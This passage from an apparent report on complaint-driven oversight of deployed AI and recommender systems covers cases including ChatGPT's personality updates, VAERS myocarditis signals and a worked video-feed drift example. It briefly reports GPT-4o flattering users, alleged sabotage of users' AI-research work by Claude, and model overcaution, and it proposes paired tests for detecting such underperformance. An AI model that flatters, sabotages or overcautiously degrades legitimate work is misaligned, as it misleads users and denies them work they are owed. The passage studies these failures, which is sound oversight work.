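People can also complain about a real change that is an improvement. Some users said GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend, though outside experts judged GPT-5 safer. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. Their distress is real, but it doesn't show whether the old personality was good for them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

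If OpenAI had simply followed complaints, it would have made ChatGPT less warm in April and warmer again in August. To decide which complaints described a departure from its mission, it could have given reviewers unlabeled replies from both versions and asked them to judge the replies by its published guidelines. The reviewers would probably have upheld the April complaints, because the guidelines discourage flattery, but they might not have upheld the August ones.

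In a more recent dispute, still unresolved, users accused Anthropic in November 2026 of training Claude to sabotage their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames some of the incidents on excessive caution by the model. The company also says that in June it removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 model. The accusation may be wrong, but users who learned of those safeguards have some reason to suspect other hidden restrictions.

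Engineers could test Anthropic's explanation by giving Claude pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated subject. For example, they could ask it to repair the same faulty program twice, describing it once as part of an AI experiment and once as part of a weather forecast. If the repairs are worse only when the program is described as AI research, the subject is affecting the work, whether through excessive caution or a deliberate restriction. If the repairs are equally poor in both cases, an ordinary fault is more likely.

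## From alarm to correction: who investigates, who decides and what they can change

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their users' complaints voluntarily. Their postmortems describe no preset rule for how many complaints would start an investigation or what the company would have to do if the complaints proved right. Dai and colleagues propose a mechanism, aggregated individual reporting, that would settle both questions in advance.

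### Reports that commit someone to act

The mechanism covers one system and everyone it affects. An administrator pools their reports and must act when certain patterns appear.

One example is a hospital that uses AI software to write up doctors' appointments. Clinicians report its mistakes, and the hospital looks across the reports for types of error that could endanger patients, since a single report can't establish a pattern. If the software tends to get medicines wrong when patients must take them on a schedule, the hospital warns its clinicians and tells the developer.

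Incident databases collect news events about any AI system, such as police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. That entry is about what the police did, and we learn little about how any one system behaves by combining it with others. Bug bounties pay people to find faults in a particular system, but the company usually fixes each fault separately and doesn't look for a pattern.

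Whether reports lead to a correction depends largely on who runs the reporting mechanism. A company that runs its own can withdraw a faulty update the same day, but it can also ignore the results. An outside group can use publicity or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and tends to run out of money. In 2021 Mozilla found that YouTube's algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of the videos its volunteers regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. But FairFare, which pools data on ride-share drivers' pay, led directly to legislation.

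With no well-known example for AI, the best evidence on whether pooled reports lead to action comes from older reporting systems.

### How 27 reports became a warning

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone about any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine could have caused it. In early 2021, Israel's health ministry told US officials of about 40 cases of myocarditis (a heart inflammation) in people aged 16 to 30 who had received Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The table shows what happened next, based on a *US government memorandum on early postvaccination myocarditis cases*, two editions of CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021), and *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021).

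| Date in 2021 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | A VAERS search finds 27 cases of inflammation in or around the heart | Officials draft answers to Israel's questions |
| 17 May | Cases cluster in young people, mostly male, after the second dose, but rates still match the baseline | Experts advise checking medical records and alerting clinicians |
| 24 May | VAERS shows more cases than expected at ages 16 to 24 after the second dose | Experts ask for guidance on diagnosis and long-term follow-up |
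| 11 June | 1,226 reports after about 296 million doses; doctors have confirmed 323 of the 484 cases they prioritised | An advisory committee prepares to meet |
| 23 June | Separate health records also indicate a raised risk, particularly in younger males | The committee continues to recommend the vaccines, and regulators add warnings |

On 17 May no rate had passed its expected level, but the experts asked for a review of medical records because the cases had so much in common. A week later, CDC published a comparison for one age group that showed an excess. The betting test described earlier could have flagged young men on 23 March, although its designers knew which illness to look for.

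*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) later examined all 1,991 reports of myocarditis received by the end of August. Of these, 1,626 met the official definition, 208 did not, and 157 lacked enough information to decide. Within seven days of a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine, the rate among boys aged 16 and 17 was 105.9 cases per million doses, compared with an expected 1.3. Among men aged 50 to 64, it was 0.7, slightly below the expected 0.8. An average across all ages would have hidden most of the danger to the boys.

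The confirmed alarm led to a warning, and the vaccine stayed in use. Gargano and colleagues estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19 over four months, against 39 to 47 expected cases of myocarditis. In an earlier case, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants led US officials to recommend postponing a rotavirus vaccine in July 1999, according to the physician Jake Scott's opinion article for CIDRAP, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. Later studies confirmed the risk, and the vaccine was taken off the market.

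Work on myocarditis also continued after the first warning. In June 2025, the FDA required both manufacturers to update their labels (FDA, 2025). According to The Medical Letter, a follow-up study had found that heart scans often remained abnormal about five months after vaccination, though nobody yet knows what that means for patients.

VAERS could not have done this alone. Officials had a separate count of doses, which VAERS usually lacks, and Oster and colleagues took expected rates from pre-pandemic insurance claims. Doctors could confirm a case with blood tests and scans. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses electronic health records, didn't depend on anyone deciding to file a report.

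Platforms have a weaker version of most of this. A company knows who saw which video, but outsiders don't, and no blood test can show that a feed has made someone miserable. Few companies follow up with people months later. One advantage they have over medicine is that they can give a random group of users the old version of a system and compare the results.

### A database that settles single cases

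The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) receives far more reports than VAERS did about myocarditis. It received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to the companies concerned (CFPB, *Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). Companies responded on time to more than 99% of those (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025*, 2026).

This works as a way of getting people an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the database. They may be underestimating its influence, since an agency can, without announcing it, use complaints to decide which companies to examine. Several academic studies have found patterns in the data, and *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how the published complaints helped to expose problems with debt collection,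 credit reporting and payday loans.

Patterns have since become harder to find. Complaints roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, when credit reporting accounted for 88% of them, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. The agency can't easily show how much of the increase was abuse. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026) notes that the CFPB checks whether the person has a relationship with the company, but not whether the allegation is accurate.

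In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of what had happened to them. According to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026), its reason was that the accounts are one-sided. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that it is also dropping its data visualisations, and that consumer advocates expect patterns of misconduct to become harder to see. The accounts are one-sided, but so were the 15 reports about the rotavirus vaccine, and officials dealt with that by investigating. The CFPB could likewise verify a random sample of complaints in each category.

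The comparison is a little unfair to the CFPB. Myocarditis is a distinct illness and officials were watching a few vaccines, whereas the CFPB deals with thousands of companies and many kinds of dispute. The complaints a platform receives are probably more like the CFPB's.

### One loop for a video app

Suppose a company runs a video app whose feed retrains every night on what people watch. The company worries that the feed will start promoting extreme dieting, so it sets up the following loop.

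| Part | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Written mission | Show people videos they are glad they watched, and don't push extreme dieting on anyone who hasn't looked for it |
| Fixed baseline | Twelve weeks in spring, checked by an audit |
| Upheld complaints | A weekly count in each of 30 categories; "unwanted diet videos" averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20 |
| Monthly survey | 4,000 answers from a random sample of everyone who used the app that month, including people who have since left; at baseline, 6% say it showed them extreme diet videos they hadn't looked for |
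| Random audit | Experts judge 4,000 randomly chosen diet videos that the feed recommended to people who had never searched for dieting; at baseline, 10% are extreme |
| Alarm rule | Audit a category within a week if its CUSUM passes 5 or the survey rises three standard errors above baseline, and every six months regardless |
| Person in charge | Ana Reis, who can halt any release and order a rollback, and who doesn't report to the team responsible for growth |
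| Rollback | A saved copy of the baseline model, ready to run |
| Check on the repair | A second audit four weeks later |

In June the feed begins to learn that people who watch cooking videos linger over before-and-after photographs. Each week, the share of these diet recommendations that is extreme rises by 0.2 percentage points, and the number of upheld complaints rises by four. Watch time is also going up. The company receives 20,000 complaints a week in total, so nobody notices four more.

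The survey in week 8 shows that 7% of people have seen unwanted extreme diet videos, which is higher than in spring but just below the alarm limit of about 7.1%. In week 10, upheld complaints reach 240 and the CUSUM passes 5. Reis halts the next release and orders an audit. The experts find 480 extreme videos among the 4,000, compared with 400 in spring. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 audits.

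Engineers then run the spring model and the current one on the same viewing histories and video collection. The spring model still recommends extreme videos 10% of the time, compared with 12% for the current one, so the nightly training caused the increase. If both had given 12%, the likely cause would have been that creators were posting more extreme videos, and a rollback wouldn't have helped. At the end of week 11, Reis restores the spring model rather than last week's version, which would have been almost as bad as the current one.

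The engineers stop rewarding watch time on diet videos, and the new version has to pass an audit before release. The second audit of the live feed, in week 15, finds 404 extreme videos. Reis also checks complaints from people who make ordinary nutrition videos, in case the repair has made their videos hard to find.

If the feed makes 10 million of these diet recommendations a week, the drift caused about 1.3 million additional extreme ones before the rollback. Over 50 weeks it would have caused more than 25 million.

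### Where the loop could break

If the mission had been vaguer, such as only "show people videos they love", a reviewer might have stopped the process at the start by rejecting the complaints because the users had watched the videos to the end. A moving baseline would have been just as damaging. If the company had reset its baseline to the current level every four weeks and restarted the CUSUM, the running total would never have exceeded 0.4.

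Users might also have lost faith in reporting. If their likelihood of reporting fell each week by 2% of its original level, there would be 192 upheld complaints in week 10, fewer than in spring. The warning would then have to come from the survey, probably around week 12. But if the drift mostly affected 15-year-olds and the company surveyed only adults, it could miss the problem until the half-yearly audit.

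An audit can also fail if experts who watch diet videos all day come to see extreme ones as normal. They may then count only 400 extreme videos again, even if there are now more. To check for this, the company should slip in old videos with settled verdicts. A smaller audit of 400 videos would be inconclusive, because the experts would expect to find 48 extreme ones instead of 40, and chance often produces a difference of eight.

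Reis may have less power than her job description suggests. The growth team will point out that watch time is up, and the chief executive may give that weight, as Facebook's did in making one correction conditional on its effect on the company's engagement metric. A stronger rule would keep the release on hold unless the chief executive overrules her in writing, with reasons. Rao and colleagues list the question of who should do the monitoring as one the field has yet to settle, so there is no standard arrangement to copy.

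The rollback depends on keeping a version that hadn't drifted, and an earlier version can have the same fault. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also flattered people. An old feed model may handle new videos badly, so the company has to test it regularly. If the company judged the repair by complaints alone, a return to 200 a week might mean only that users had stopped complaining about a problem that remained.

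### What the law adds

The company in this example adopted this loop voluntarily. The law can require parts of it, but legal duties on complaints mostly concern individual cases.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Duty on a single complaint | Duty on patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except small ones | Review it free of charge, not solely by automated means, and reverse a decision that proves unfounded | None |
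| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same platforms | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding | None for the platform; the outside body reports its results to a regulator every year |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | None | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
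| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| UK super-complaints | Ofcom, the regulator | None | Consider evidence from eligible organisations about harmful features or conduct, and respond |

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, so complaints under Article 20 mainly let users test whether a platform is following its own rules. A platform could comply with Article 20 without ever correcting the classifier that caused the mistakes users complained about. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes under Article 21, has begun to publish recurring errors, but it can't order a platform to change its system.

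Article 34 comes closest to requiring a search for drift. The largest platforms must consider how their moderation and recommendation systems affect people, including effects on free expression, public health and children's rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. But Article 34 sets no alarm threshold and doesn't specifically require companies to analyse complaints. The diet drift lasted 11 weeks, so it could fall entirely between two annual assessments, and a company could argue that nightly retraining isn't a new feature that needs its own assessment.

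Post-market monitoring under the AI Act is more continuous, but the Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and doesn't list ordinary video feeds or moderation classifiers. The monitoring has also, in effect, been delayed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

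Since the end of 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has let organisations bring evidence of a pattern directly to Ofcom through a super-complaint. The complaint can concern significant harm to users or to free expression. If it covers only one service, the issue must be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people. Ofcom's response may lead to an investigation, but a super-complaint doesn't oblige the company to change anything. Ofcom's guidance on risk assessments affects companies more directly, because it lists user complaints among the core evidence they should consider.

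### What it costs

Reviewers can't judge a complaint about unwanted diet videos without knowing what the person had searched for, and that history could reveal an eating disorder. The company could ask people to attach their recent recommendations and searches, then delete them after the decision. The audit needs only the video and whether the viewer had ever searched for dieting. Stricter privacy can make complaints harder to investigate, as Anthropic found when its engineers couldn't read many of the replies that users were complaining about.

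Auditing 4,000 videos at two minutes each takes about 133 hours. Doing this twice a year in all 30 categories would take about 8,000 hours, or more than four full-time reviewers. False alarms would add much less work. With 30 CUSUMs, the company should expect about three a year, which would add some 400 hours of auditing and delay three releases by a week. A company that can't afford the full programme should cut routine audits in the less serious categories before it makes its alarms less sensitive. The survey also takes users' time, since at a 2% response rate it requires 200,000 invitations a month.

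When managers earn bonuses for reducing complaints, they are tempted to make complaining difficult, and this is the hardest problem to control. Even a well-meant change can ruin a baseline. The CFPB overhauled its complaint portal to deter abuse, but this may also discourage people with genuine grievances. In October 2026, the US health department announced changes that would instead increase reports to VAERS (HHS, 2026). They include paying doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Scott supports making VAERS easier to use, but objects that payments would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose.

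The video company could reduce this risk by putting Reis in charge of the complaint form instead of the feed team. She could also track how many people open the form without sending it. If 60% of people who opened the form sent a complaint in spring but only 30% did in autumn, the form has probably become harder to use, and she shouldn't treat a fall in complaints as good news.
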